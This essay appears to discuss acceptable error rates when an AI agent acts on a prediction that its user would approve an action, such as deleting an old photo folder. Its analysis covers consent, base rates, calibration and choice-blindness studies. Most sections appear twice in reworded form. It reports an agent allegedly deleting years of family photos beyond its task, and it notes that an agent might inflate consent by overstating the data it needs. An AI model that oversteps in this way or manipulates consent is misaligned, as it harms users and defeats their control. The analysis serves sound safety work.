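# Acceptable error rates for acting on an AI's prediction of a person's endorsement

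## What it means to predict endorsement, and the two ways to be wrong

AI agents carry out tasks for a person by taking actions such as moving files, sending messages, booking travel and spending money. Sooner or later an agent reaches a step its user never mentioned, and it must either ask or predict what the user would say and act on that prediction. Asking every time works badly. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points to website cookie banners, which have mostly taught people to click without reading. An agent could ask only when it is unsure, but the same paper describes how unsure it should be as an open question. Answering it requires deciding how often the agent may guess wrong, and in which direction.

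An AI assistant that manages the files on someone's laptop might find the disk nearly full. The largest item is an old folder of photos that nobody has opened for years, and the assistant estimates that the owner would approve of deleting it. The owner is on a flight and won't answer for some hours. Should the assistant delete the folder?

In a similar case, recorded in the AI Incident Database in February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov alleged that Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork deleted about 15 years of family photos. He had asked it to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reported that the agent used terminal commands, which bypassed the Trash folder. Standard recovery tools failed, but Apple's support staff eventually helped the couple get the photos back through an iCloud feature. Davidov gave the permission,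 but the desktop was his wife's, so it matters whose approval the agent should have tried to predict.

### Endorsement, instruction and consent

Endorsement is the approval a person gives, or would give, to a particular action under stated conditions. Attributed endorsement is endorsement that a system predicts without asking the person.

The first definition concerns approval of a particular action under stated conditions, and both limits matter. An owner who wants more free space has not necessarily approved of losing these photos. The same owner might say yes while believing that a copy exists online, but no after learning that there is none. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, David Enoch (2017) describes a person about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. The person would refuse to be held back if asked now, but would agree if told about the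 bridge. "Would they approve?" therefore has two correct answers, and nobody can mark a prediction right or wrong until someone specifies which one counts.

Endorsing an action is different from instructing someone to do it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several targets an AI system could aim at, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests, and uses King Midas to show how following instructions can go wrong. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, but it was not what he wanted. In the photo case, by contrast, the owner may well endorse the deletion but never told the assistant to do it. Technical permission doesn't take the place of an instruction either. The assistant's settings may let it delete any file on the disk, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners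 make permission decisions, notes that agents can stay within such limits and still go beyond what the user intended.

Actual consent is something a person does. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) begins with a traveller who is late for a flight and asks to borrow your car. If you agree, you waive your right that the traveller leave the car alone, and taking it no longer wrongs you in the way it would have. Some philosophers think this waiver requires only the right state of mind, while others think you must also communicate it, or at least try to. In the photo case, an owner who has never thought about the folder hasn't consented to anything on either view.

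Enoch defends a limited role for hypothetical consent, where the owner has not consented but would. The standard objection is that consent is a power, and powers have their effect only when someone exercises them. A runner doesn't get the medal just because she would have won under other conditions. Enoch thinks this objection proves too much. When an unconscious patient in an emergency room needs a blood transfusion, it does seem to matter morally that she would have agreed to it.

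But an assistant is in a weaker position than even this defence allows for, because it has only an estimate of whether its owner would say yes. Attributed endorsement therefore differs from consent in two ways. The owner might not have said yes, and even an owner who would have said yes didn't say it. Better prediction reduces only the first problem, which is also the only one that error rates measure.

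Predicting that a person would endorse an action is also different from judging that the action would be good for them. Medical ethics has long separated the two in the rules for surrogates, the people (usually relatives) who decide for patients who cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that a surrogate who uses the "substituted judgment" standard reconstructs what this patient would have wanted, while one who uses the "best interests" standard asks what would be good for the patient, traditionally by asking what a reasonable person would want. Attributed endorsement belongs with substituted judgment. For example, a person may want to keep all four hundred blurred pictures of their dead dog even if keeping them does the person no good.

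In practice the two can merge. Surrogates have mainly used the best-interests standard when they know little about the patient's own values. A system that knows little about its user is in a similar position, because it can mostly predict only what a typical person would want. That may be a decent guess, but it will be least accurate for people who differ most from the typical person.

### Four outcomes, two of them errors

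The assistant either deletes the folder or keeps it, and the owner either endorses the deletion or doesn't.

| | The owner endorses the deletion | The owner does not endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant deletes the folder without asking | Correct attribution: the space is free and the owner is content | False attribution: the photos are gone against the owner's wishes |
| The assistant keeps the folder | Missed endorsement: the disk stays full for no reason | Correct restraint: the photos stay, as the owner wants |

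False attribution is the error of acting on a prediction that a person endorses an action when they do not. Missed endorsement is the error of holding back when the person would have endorsed the action. One error can do much more harm than the other, and choosing a threshold (the lowest probability of endorsement at which the system may act without asking) is largely a matter of estimating how much more.

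The two errors also differ in how easily people notice them. An owner who discovers that the photos are gone will complain, but if the disk stays full, the owner may never learn that the assistant considered deleting the folder and decided against it. A log of complaints will therefore undercount missed endorsements. It will also miss some false attributions, since people can take years to look for old photos.

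If the assistant asks and the owner answers in time, the case falls outside the table. If the answer comes too late, the assistant has in effect kept the folder, which is a missed endorsement if the owner would have said yes.

### Four measures, on 100 folders

Suppose 100 owners each have such a folder, and 90 of them would endorse deleting it. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the person would endorse the action, is 90%.

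Suppose the assistant now works through all 100 cases. In 40 it is too unsure to decide, so it asks. It decides the other 60 alone, so its coverage, the share of cases in which it is confident enough to decide without asking, is 60%. Among those 60, it deletes 50 folders and keeps 10. Of the 50 owners whose folders it deleted, 48 endorse the deletion and 2 do not. Its precision, the share of its predictions of endorsement that were correct, is therefore 48 out of 50, or 96%. Of the 10 owners whose folders it kept, 4 would have endorsed deletion.

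An "acceptable error rate" means very little unless its denominator is stated. This assistant made two false attributions, which is 2% of all cases, 4% of its deletions, and 20% of the 10 owners who objected. All three figures are correct, and someone selling the assistant will be tempted to quote the 2%. The 4% is the chance that a given deletion was unwanted, and the 20% is the chance that the assistant will delete a folder when its owner objects.

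Calibration is the match between the confidence a system reports and how often its predictions are right. If the assistant reports a 90% chance of endorsement for each of 100 folders and about 90 of the owners do endorse, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 do, it is overconfident, and anyone who set the threshold at 90% has in effect been using a threshold of 70% without knowing it.

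Precision depends heavily on the base rate of endorsement, which is easy to overlook when a system moves from one kind of decision to another. A predictor might correctly recognise 80% of the people who endorse an action and 80% of those who object, and never ask before deciding. If 90 people in 100 endorse the action, it acts for 72 of them and against the wishes of 2 objectors, so its precision is 97%. If 60 endorse it, the predictor acts for 48 and against 8, and precision falls to 86%. If only 10 endorse it, as might happen if the folder held last summer's photos, it acts for 8 and against 18. Precision is then 31%, even though the predictor recognises endorsers and objectors as accurately as before.

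Base rates can vary widely within a single product. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a single step but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 97% probably overstates how often users endorse a step, because it measures only what they click. Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex, and *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue.

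### Why overall accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, and reports of a model's performance tend to put it first. It can be nearly useless for this purpose. If 90 of 100 owners approve, a system that always predicts approval is 90% accurate but wrong about every owner who objects.

The other measures don't reveal the problem either. The AI deletes 100 folders and 90 of the owners are content, so its precision is 90%. Its coverage is 100% because it never asks. If it reports 90% confidence every time, it is also perfectly calibrated. The problem shows up only in the error rate among the objectors, all 10 of whom lose their photos.

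A second system, which tries to tell people apart, correctly identifies 78 of the 90 endorsers and 7 of the 10 objectors. It gets 85 cases right, so it is less accurate than the first system, which deletes everything and gets 90 right. The second system makes 3 false attributions instead of 10, but it misses 12 endorsements, while the first misses none. If both errors matter equally, the first system is better, with 10 errors against 15. If a false attribution is twice as bad as a missed endorsement, the second system is better. Comparing the systems by accuracy assumes that the two errors are equally bad, which is hard to believe when the deleted photos may be impossible to recover.

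Google gives a more extreme example in its guidance for machine-learning developers. If one class makes up 1% of cases, a model that never predicts that class is 99% accurate. Google advises developers to avoid accuracy for data this imbalanced and to choose a measure based on which mistake is worse.

Research on predicting consent shows the same thing. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether people would let an AI agent share their personal data. The participants had allowed 5,244 of 7,563 requests, so a rule of always sharing would have been right 69% of the time. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, the model was right slightly less often, 66.9% of the time. But the model would have shared only about 31% of what people had refused to share, while the rule would have shared all of it, so I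 would not want the rule applied to my own data, whatever its accuracy.

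## What it means to predict endorsement, and the two ways to be wrong

AI agents carry out tasks for a person by taking actions such as moving files, sending messages, booking travel and spending money. Sooner or later an agent reaches a step that its user never mentioned. It can then stop and ask, or predict what the user would say and follow that prediction. Asking every time works badly. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of website cookie banners, which have mostly taught people to click out of habit. An agent could ask only when it is unsure, but according to the same paper, how unsure it should be before asking is still an open question. Answering it requires deciding how often the agent may guess wrong, and in which direction.

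Suppose an AI assistant manages the files on someone's laptop, and the disk is nearly full. The largest item is an old folder of photos that nobody has opened for years, and the assistant predicts that the laptop's owner would approve of deleting it. The owner is on a flight and won't answer for several hours. Should the assistant delete the folder?

A February 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database records an allegation by the venture capitalist Nick Davidov that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's AI agent, deleted about 15 years of family photos. Davidov had asked it to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, the agent used terminal commands, which bypassed the Trash folder. Standard recovery tools failed, but Apple's support staff eventually helped to get the photos back through an iCloud feature. Davidov gave permission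 for the task, but the desktop was his wife's, so it matters whose approval an agent is trying to predict.

### Endorsement, instruction and consent

Endorsement is the approval a person gives, or would give, to a particular action under stated conditions. Attributed endorsement is endorsement that a system predicts without asking the person.

The approval is for a particular action, so an owner who wants more free space has not necessarily approved of losing these photos. It also holds only under stated conditions. The same owner might say yes while believing that a copy exists online, and no on learning that there is none. David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes someone about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. This person would object to being held back, but would agree to it if they knew about the danger. "Would they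 approve?" therefore has two correct answers, and nobody can mark a prediction right or wrong until someone specifies which one counts.

An instruction is different from an endorsement. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several possible targets for an AI system, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests, and uses King Midas to show how following instructions can go wrong. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, but it was not what he wanted. The photo case is the reverse, since the owner may well endorse the deletion but never told the assistant to do it. Technical permission is also different from endorsement. The assistant's settings may let it delete any file on the disk, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, observes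 that agents can stay inside such boundaries and still go beyond what the user intended.

Actual consent is something a person does. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) begins with the example of a traveller late for a flight who asks to borrow your car. If you agree, you waive your right that the traveller leave the car alone, and taking it no longer wrongs you in the way it would have. Some philosophers think the waiver requires only the right state of mind, while others think you must also communicate it, or at least try to. On either view, an owner in the photo case who has never thought about the folder hasn't consented to anything.

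Enoch defends a limited role for hypothetical consent, the fact that the owner *would* consent. The standard objection is that consent is a power, and powers have their effect only when someone exercises them. Similarly, a runner doesn't get the medal just because she would have won under other conditions. Enoch thinks this objection fails in some cases. When an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, for example, it seems to matter morally that she would have agreed to it.

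But an assistant has less to go on than this example supposes, because it can only estimate whether its owner would say yes. This leaves two gaps between attributed endorsement and consent. The owner might not have said yes, and even an owner who would have said yes did not actually say it. Better prediction narrows only the first gap, which is also the only one that error rates measure.

Endorsement is also different from a judgement that the action would be good for the person, though the two are easily confused. Medical ethics has long separated them in the rules for surrogates, the people (usually relatives) who decide for patients who cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that a surrogate who uses the "substituted judgment" standard reconstructs what this patient would have wanted, while one who uses the "best interests"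 standard asks what would be good for the patient, traditionally by asking what a reasonable person would want. Attributed endorsement is closer to substituted judgment because it concerns what this particular person would want. For example, a dog's owner may want to keep all four hundred blurred pictures of the dog after it dies, even if keeping them does the owner no good.

In practice, predicting what a person would endorse can end up close to judging their best interests. Surrogates have mainly used the best-interests standard when they know little about the patient's own values. A system with little data on its user is in a similar position, and its predictions will mostly reflect what a typical person would want. That may be a decent guess, but it will be worst for the least typical people.

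### Four outcomes, two of them errors

The assistant either deletes the folder or keeps it, and the owner either endorses the deletion or doesn't.

| | The owner endorses the deletion | The owner does not endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant deletes the folder without asking | Correct attribution: the space is free and the owner is content | False attribution: the photos are gone against the owner's wishes |
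| The assistant keeps the folder | Missed endorsement: the disk stays full for no reason | Correct restraint: the photos stay, as the owner wants |

False attribution is predicting that a person endorses an action, and acting on that prediction, when they do not. Missed endorsement is holding back when the person would have endorsed the action. One error can be much more harmful than the other, and choosing a threshold (the lowest probability of endorsement at which the system may act without asking) is largely a matter of judging how much more.

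The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. An owner who discovers that the photos are gone will complain, but one whose disk stayed full may never learn that deleting the folder was an option, so a log of complaints will undercount missed endorsements. It will also miss some false attributions, because people can take years to look for old photos.

If the assistant asks the owner and gets an answer in time, the case no longer belongs in the table. If the answer arrives too late to be useful, the assistant has in effect kept the folder, which is a missed endorsement if the owner would have said yes.

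### Four measures, on 100 folders

Suppose 100 owners each have such a folder, and 90 of them would endorse deleting it. The base rate is the share of cases in which people would endorse the action, calculated without using any prediction, and here it is 90%.

The assistant now works through all 100 cases. In 40 it is too unsure to decide, so it asks. It decides the other 60 alone, so its coverage, the share of cases in which it is confident enough to decide without asking, is 60%. It deletes 50 of those 60 folders and keeps 10. Of the 50 owners whose folders it deleted, 48 endorse the deletion, so its precision, the share of its predictions of endorsement that were correct, is 96%. Of the 10 owners whose folders it kept, 4 would have endorsed deletion.

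An "acceptable error rate" means very little without its denominator. This assistant made two false attributions, which is 2% of all cases, 4% of its deletions, and 20% of the 10 cases in which the owner objected. All three figures are correct, but someone selling the assistant will be tempted to quote the 2% because it is the lowest. The 4% is the chance that a given deletion was unwanted, and the 20% is the chance that the assistant will delete a folder when its owner objects.

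Calibration is the match between the confidence a system reports and how often it is right. Suppose the assistant reports a 90% chance of endorsement for each of 100 folders. If about 90 of the owners endorse, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 do, it is overconfident, and a 90% threshold lets it act when the chance of endorsement is only 70%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is easy to overlook when a system moves from one kind of decision to another. Suppose a predictor correctly recognises 80% of the people who endorse an action and 80% of those who object, and never asks. If 90 people in 100 endorse the action, it acts for 72 of them and against the wishes of 2 objectors, so its precision is 97%. With 60 endorsers, it acts for 48 and against 8, and precision falls to 86%. With 10 endorsers, as there might be if the folder held last summer's photos, it acts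 for 8 and against 18, and precision falls to 31%, even though it still recognises 80% of each group.

The base rate of approval can vary widely within a single product. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a single step but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 97% probably overstates how often users endorse the step, because it counts clicks. Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex, and *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue.

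### Why overall accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that turn out right, is often the default measure of a model, but it can be close to useless for this purpose. If 90 of 100 owners approve, a system that always predicts approval is 90% accurate but wrong about all 10 objectors.

It also scores well on the other measures. Its precision is 90%, since it deletes 100 folders and 90 of the owners are content. Its coverage is 100%, because it never asks. If it reports 90% confidence every time, it is even perfectly calibrated. The flaw shows up when we look at just the owners who object, because all 10 of them lose their photos.

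A system that tries to tell people apart correctly identifies 78 of the 90 endorsers and 7 of the 10 objectors. It gets 85 cases right, so it is less accurate than the indiscriminate system, which gets 90 right. But it makes 3 false attributions instead of 10, and misses 12 endorsements instead of none. If both errors are equally bad, deleting everything is better, with 10 errors against 15. If a false attribution is twice as bad as a missed endorsement, the system that tries to tell people apart is better, with a weighted total of 18 against 20. Comparing the systems by accuracy assumes that the two errors are equally bad, which is hard to believe when the owner may never get the photos back.

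Google, in its guidance for machine-learning developers, gives a more extreme example in which one class makes up 1% of cases, so a model that never predicts that class is 99% accurate. It recommends avoiding accuracy as a measure for data this imbalanced and choosing a measure based on which mistake is worse.

Research on real decisions shows the same thing. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) describes a model that predicts whether people would let an AI agent share their personal data. Participants allowed 5,244 of 7,563 requests, so a rule of always sharing would have been right 69% of the time. Without a record of a person's earlier decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than the rule. But it would have shared about 31% of the data people had refused to share, whereas the rule would have shared all of it.

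### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

The standard statistical names for the two errors, false positive and false negative, are ambiguous in this field. "Positive" means whatever a system is designed to detect, and some systems are designed to detect endorsement while others are designed to detect its absence.

Wu and colleagues define a positive as a permission that the person grants, so a false positive means sharing data against the person's wishes. Given full records of past decisions, their model made that error on 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so a positive there is a block. A false positive is then a harmless action that the classifier blocked, and the rate on ordinary traffic is 0.4%.

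The 15.2% should be compared with the classifier's false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions it let through. That rate was 17% on a small set of 52 real cases in which the coding agent had overstepped. Comparing 15.2% with 0.4% instead would make the coding agent's check look nearly forty times safer.

| | Permission predictor | Coding agent's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A "positive" is | a request the person grants | an action the classifier blocks |
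| False attribution appears as | false positive, 15.2% | false negative, 17% |
| Missed endorsement appears as | false negative, 14.8% | false positive, 0.4% |

Even the matched rows are only roughly comparable, since one system predicts choices about data in imagined scenarios and the other classifies commands in real coding sessions. But "false attribution" and "missed endorsement" keep their meaning across systems, because they describe what happened to the person rather than what the classifier was built to detect.

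## Choosing what the prediction is checked against

Counting false attributions requires first choosing which of a person's possible answers the prediction has to match. There are three plausible standards. The immediate answer is what the person would say if asked now. The considered answer is what they would say if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. The later verdict is what they say after they have lived with the result of the action.

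### One deletion, three standards

Suppose the assistant deletes old photo folders belonging to three owners, Ana, Ben and Chloe.

Ana would have said yes if asked, because she believes the photos are also online. They aren't, and she would have said no if she had known. But she never looks for them again, and she is pleased with the free space.

If asked beforehand, Ben would have refused to let the AI delete his photo folder, because he never lets software delete a photo. The folder held only blurred duplicates, and ten minutes of looking through it would have changed his mind. After the AI deleted it, he was glad it was gone.

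Chloe knows no other copy exists, has thought about it, and would have said yes. A year later, a friend who appears in many of the pictures dies, and Chloe wishes she still had them.

| | Immediate answer | Considered answer | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No: false attribution | Yes |
| Ben | No: false attribution | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | No: false attribution |

The assistant made one false attribution in three deletions under every standard, but it was wrong about a different owner under each one. Two testers using different standards could therefore report the same error rate without agreeing on any of the errors.

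The standards also differ in how hard they are to check. Testers can collect immediate answers by asking, as Wu and colleagues did to grade their permission predictor. They must inform people and give them time before collecting considered answers. They have to wait for later verdicts, and they learn little from them about missed endorsements, because an owner whose folder the AI didn't delete has no deletion to judge.

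### Answers based on wrong information

The immediate answer is the easiest to collect, but people often give it without knowing the relevant facts. For example, advance directives, forms that record a person's treatment wishes in case they later cannot speak, often ask whether the person wants cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stops. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) analysed a survey that asked this question of 1,469 people in Switzerland aged 58 and over. About 65% wanted resuscitation.

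The survey's respondents also chose one of four ranges for the chance that a 70-year-old who receives CPR outside a hospital will leave hospital alive. The true figure is below 8%, but only 9.3% chose the lowest range, 0–25%. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation than those who overestimated survival, after adjustment for age, education, health and other characteristics.

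Respondents answered only once, so the survey cannot show that correcting the mistake would change anyone's answer. People who already dislike the idea of resuscitation may have read more about it. However, Meier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clinicians told patients the odds before asking, and most of those patients declined. The survey question also left out alternatives such as comfort care, so some respondents may have chosen CPR because refusing it sounded like abandonment. A system trained on these answers could predict "resuscitate" and match most people's immediate answers but get many of their considered answers wrong.

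When an AI agent asks the question, it may also be the source of the wrong information. Wu and colleagues asked participants which data an agent would need for a task, and then whether they would let it share each item. Five of the 20 permission questions included data that the task did not require, and all 20 carried a warning that the agent might collect unnecessary data. Participants allowed sharing in 78.2% of decisions when they believed the unnecessary data was necessary, and in about 38% when they recognised that it was not.

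Trusting people may be more likely both to believe an agent and to share their data, so the belief may not explain the whole gap. But if the belief explains much of the gap, an agent can improve its measured accuracy by overstating what it needs, because the overstatement helps persuade people to agree, as the agent predicted. Some approvals may reflect no belief, since people also click through permission prompts from habit.

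### Answers that change over time

Even well-informed people don't always give the same answer twice. Much of the evidence comes from studies that asked patients repeatedly about end-of-life treatment, and the two main reviews of those studies seem to disagree. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences were stable. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 newer studies covering 5,711 patients, and in 10 of the studies at least half of the patients changed their preferences at least once.

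Part of the disagreement comes from how often researchers asked. The studies in the newer review questioned patients between two and seven times, and among the better-quality studies, each extra round was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing their answers. We would expect an increase even if patients in all the studies were equally steady. If every patient has a 10% chance of switching between one interview and the next, 10% will have changed at least once after two interviews, and 47% after seven. The useful figure for checking a predictor is how often two answers match, because the share of people who ever changed grows with every interview.

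Some changes have an obvious reason. Murali and colleagues found that changes were linked to patients' health, emotional state and understanding of their prognosis. But I.M. Matters (2012) describes a two-year study in which nearly half of the patients were inconsistent, including some whose health had not changed.

Stability also depends on the question. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed a small group of frail older people for 24 weeks and asked how important various goals were to them. Only 61% gave stable answers about extending life, compared with 86% about being comfortable. Answers about extending life would be much harder to predict, and a single average across both questions would hide this.

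Written documents can make people's preferences look more stable than they are. In *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021) studied 5,646 older Americans who had reported twice on the treatment limits in their living wills. Only 700, or 12%, reported a change over eight years. But people can change their minds without rewriting a living will, just as an owner can change their mind about old photos without opening the assistant's settings.

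### Answers that people accept as their own

Experiments at Lund University in Sweden suggest that showing people their earlier answers and asking for confirmation is a poor way to clean up a record.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% including those they reported in interviews afterwards. Some justified their choice by describing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

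The effect extends beyond faces. When Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas that people had just chosen, participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions by asking 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements on subjects such as government surveillance of email. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place. When participants read their answers aloud, 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own, and they often argued for it coherently. Having a strong opinion helped only partly, since people missed 31% of the reversals even where they had chosen the most extreme rating.

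Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet about it. In their computer version, 41 people chose between colour photographs and then explained their choices. They objected to 56.4% of the swaps on the spot. The figure rises to 92.1% with the swaps they picked out afterwards from a sheet of all the pairs. Ten people never objected during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. Participants' pupils also widened during swaps they didn't mention, which suggests surprise.

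If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the Lund experiments suggest. But noticing a wrong entry in a record doesn't correct it unless the person speaks up, so an assistant that shows its owner a list of stored preferences shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as confirmation.

### Self-agreement as a ceiling

If people don't always agree with themselves, that limits how often any predictor can agree with them. Suppose testers ask 100 owners on two different days whether they would endorse deleting a folder, and 90 give the same answer both times. Self-agreement is then 90%, and even the best possible predictor can't be expected to match an owner's answer much more often than that.

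Perhaps 80 of the owners always give the same answer, while the other 20 choose between two answers at random. About half of those 20 repeat their answer by chance, which makes 90 matches in total. The best predictor is right about all 80 consistent owners and half of the rest, so it is also right 90% of the time.

But perhaps every owner has a usual answer and gives it 95% of the time. An owner's two answers then match if both are usual (0.95 × 0.95) or both are unusual (0.05 × 0.05), which happens about 90% of the time. A predictor that always gives each owner's usual answer is right 95% of the time, so it agrees with the owners slightly more often than they agree with themselves.

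If people asked the same yes-or-no question twice give the same answer a fraction *s* of the time, the ceiling on a prediction's accuracy is between *s* and (1 + √(2*s* − 1)) / 2. When *s* is 90%, the ceiling is between 90% and about 95%. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between the same pairs of faces twice in one session. When the experimenters had not interfered, people chose the same face 93.3% of the time, so the ceiling for predicting those choices is between 93% and 97%. Because of this ceiling, some tests of digital twins (language models that answer as a particular person would) include a retest.

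The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent and that the predictor has no information about what affects a person's answer on a given day. A predictor could exceed the ceiling if its input showed, for instance, that the owner had just lost an hour's work to a full disk. The answers can also be dependent, because owners who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes self-agreement look higher than it is.

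A reported accuracy far above the ceiling suggests a faulty test, perhaps one in which the predictor had already seen the answers. The ceiling also affects how much an assistant gains by asking when it is unsure. If 20 owners answer at random, an assistant that can identify them can ask those 20 and make no errors on the rest. If every owner departs from their usual answer 5% of the time, asking some of them doesn't reduce the error rate for the others, and 1 deletion in 20 will still go against what the owner would have said that day. Two rounds of questions produce about 90% agreement in both situations, so testers need a third or fourth round to see whether the same people keep changing their answers.

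### Considered answers that nobody has given

Checking the prediction against the person's considered answer deals with the problem of ignorance, and Enoch's unstable bridge example shows why this is attractive. But in most cases, nobody has given a considered answer.

Suppose a developer claims that owners would endorse deleting their old folders if they thought about it properly. When an owner objects, the developer can reply that this owner hasn't thought about it enough. If the owner thinks for another hour and still objects, the developer can always mention some fact the owner has overlooked. No refusal counts against the prediction, so the developer can report as few false attributions as they like.

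The designers of a hospital system might argue that a patient who wants CPR probably overestimates her chances and would refuse it if she knew the odds. In the resuscitation survey, about a third of the Swiss respondents refused CPR. Adding the 18-point difference raises refusals among the well-informed to about half, so the designers would be wrong about the other half.

Testers can avoid this by collecting considered answers from real people. They decide in advance which facts matter, explain those facts to a sample of users, give them a fixed time to think, and accept whatever they then say. For users outside the sample, it is safer to use a predicted considered answer to stop an action than to override a refusal. Enoch's bridge is an exception because there may be no time to explain the danger before the person steps onto it, which is rarely the case with a full disk.

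### Approval that the action produced

A later verdict at least comes from the person concerned. But the action may have created the approval that seems to justify it.

In the experiment with repeated choices, the researchers also secretly swapped some of the faces. When participants were given the face they had rejected and didn't notice, they chose their original face again only 43.8% of the time in the second round. More often, they chose the face they had rejected earlier in the session.

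The change can last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people rated political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. A week later, 41% of the accepted answers were on the opposite side from the original rating, compared with 12% of the unaltered answers. Explaining an altered answer, rather than only confirming it, moved people's ratings about 10 points further on a 100-point scale in a follow-up a few minutes later.

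These participants believed they had made the choice themselves. An owner who knows that an assistant deleted the photos without asking doesn't believe that, and may well be furious. The experiments are more relevant to an assistant that presents the deletion as the owner's decision, or that asks the owner to explain a preference it has only guessed at.

Deletion also makes later approval more likely by removing the evidence for an objection. The owner can no longer browse the folder and find a picture they would have wanted to keep.

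Objections can also mislead. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if they had reached them through an incorrect action. Some regrets are also due to luck. Chloe's depends on a death that no assistant could have predicted, so testers can learn little from it about how well the assistant understood her.

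Testers can measure how much an action changes what people endorse by comparing people for whom the assistant acted with people for whom it didn't. They could keep hidden backups, delete a random half of the folders, and later ask all the owners whether they're glad about the result. If 90% of the owners whose folders were deleted are glad they're gone, and 90% of the other owners are glad they still have theirs, the owners are mostly approving of whatever happened.

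### What to write down before testing

Evaluators have to choose the standard before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the one with the lowest error rate. For most everyday actions, the best standard is the person's immediate answer to a neutral question that states the main facts. Stating the facts corrects the person's most important mistakes without inventing an answer for them. Later verdicts are still worth collecting because they can reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about.

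Before testing begins, the testers should write down:

- The exact action. "Delete this folder permanently" and "free up some space" will get different answers.
- Whose endorsement counts. On a shared or borrowed computer, this may not be the person who gave the instruction.
- The standard. For considered answers, this includes the facts that people will learn and the time they will have to think.
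- The wording of the question. Someone other than the agent under test should write it, since the agent's description can sway the answer.
- When people will answer, and how long an answer stays valid.
- How to count silence, "don't know" and changes of mind.
- How many people will answer again, how many times, and after what interval.

A short entry for the photo folder could cover the permanent deletion of a folder that nobody has opened for three years. On the day of the prediction, the testers ask the laptop's owner, "This is the only copy of these 2,000 photos. Should the assistant delete it to free 20 gigabytes?" Silence and "don't know" count as no. Two hundred owners answer the same question again after two weeks and after four, and the testers publish how often the owners' answers stay the same, alongside the assistant's error rate.

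## Deriving the confidence needed to act, ask or hold back

Once testers have settled what counts as endorsement, they can use the losses from the assistant's two possible errors to calculate how sure it must be. Let *p* be the probability that the owner endorses deleting the photo folder, *F* the loss from a false attribution and *M* the loss from a missed endorsement, with both losses measured in the same unit, such as money or minutes. A correct decision has a loss of zero.

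If the assistant deletes the folder, it makes a false attribution with probability 1 − *p*. The expected cost, meaning the average over many cases like this one, is therefore (1 − *p*)*F*. If the assistant keeps the folder, it misses an endorsement with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *pM*. Deleting is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), and dividing by *F* + *M* gives the threshold:

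*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Only the cost ratio, *F*/*M*, affects the result.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Highest acceptable chance of a false attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1 in 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

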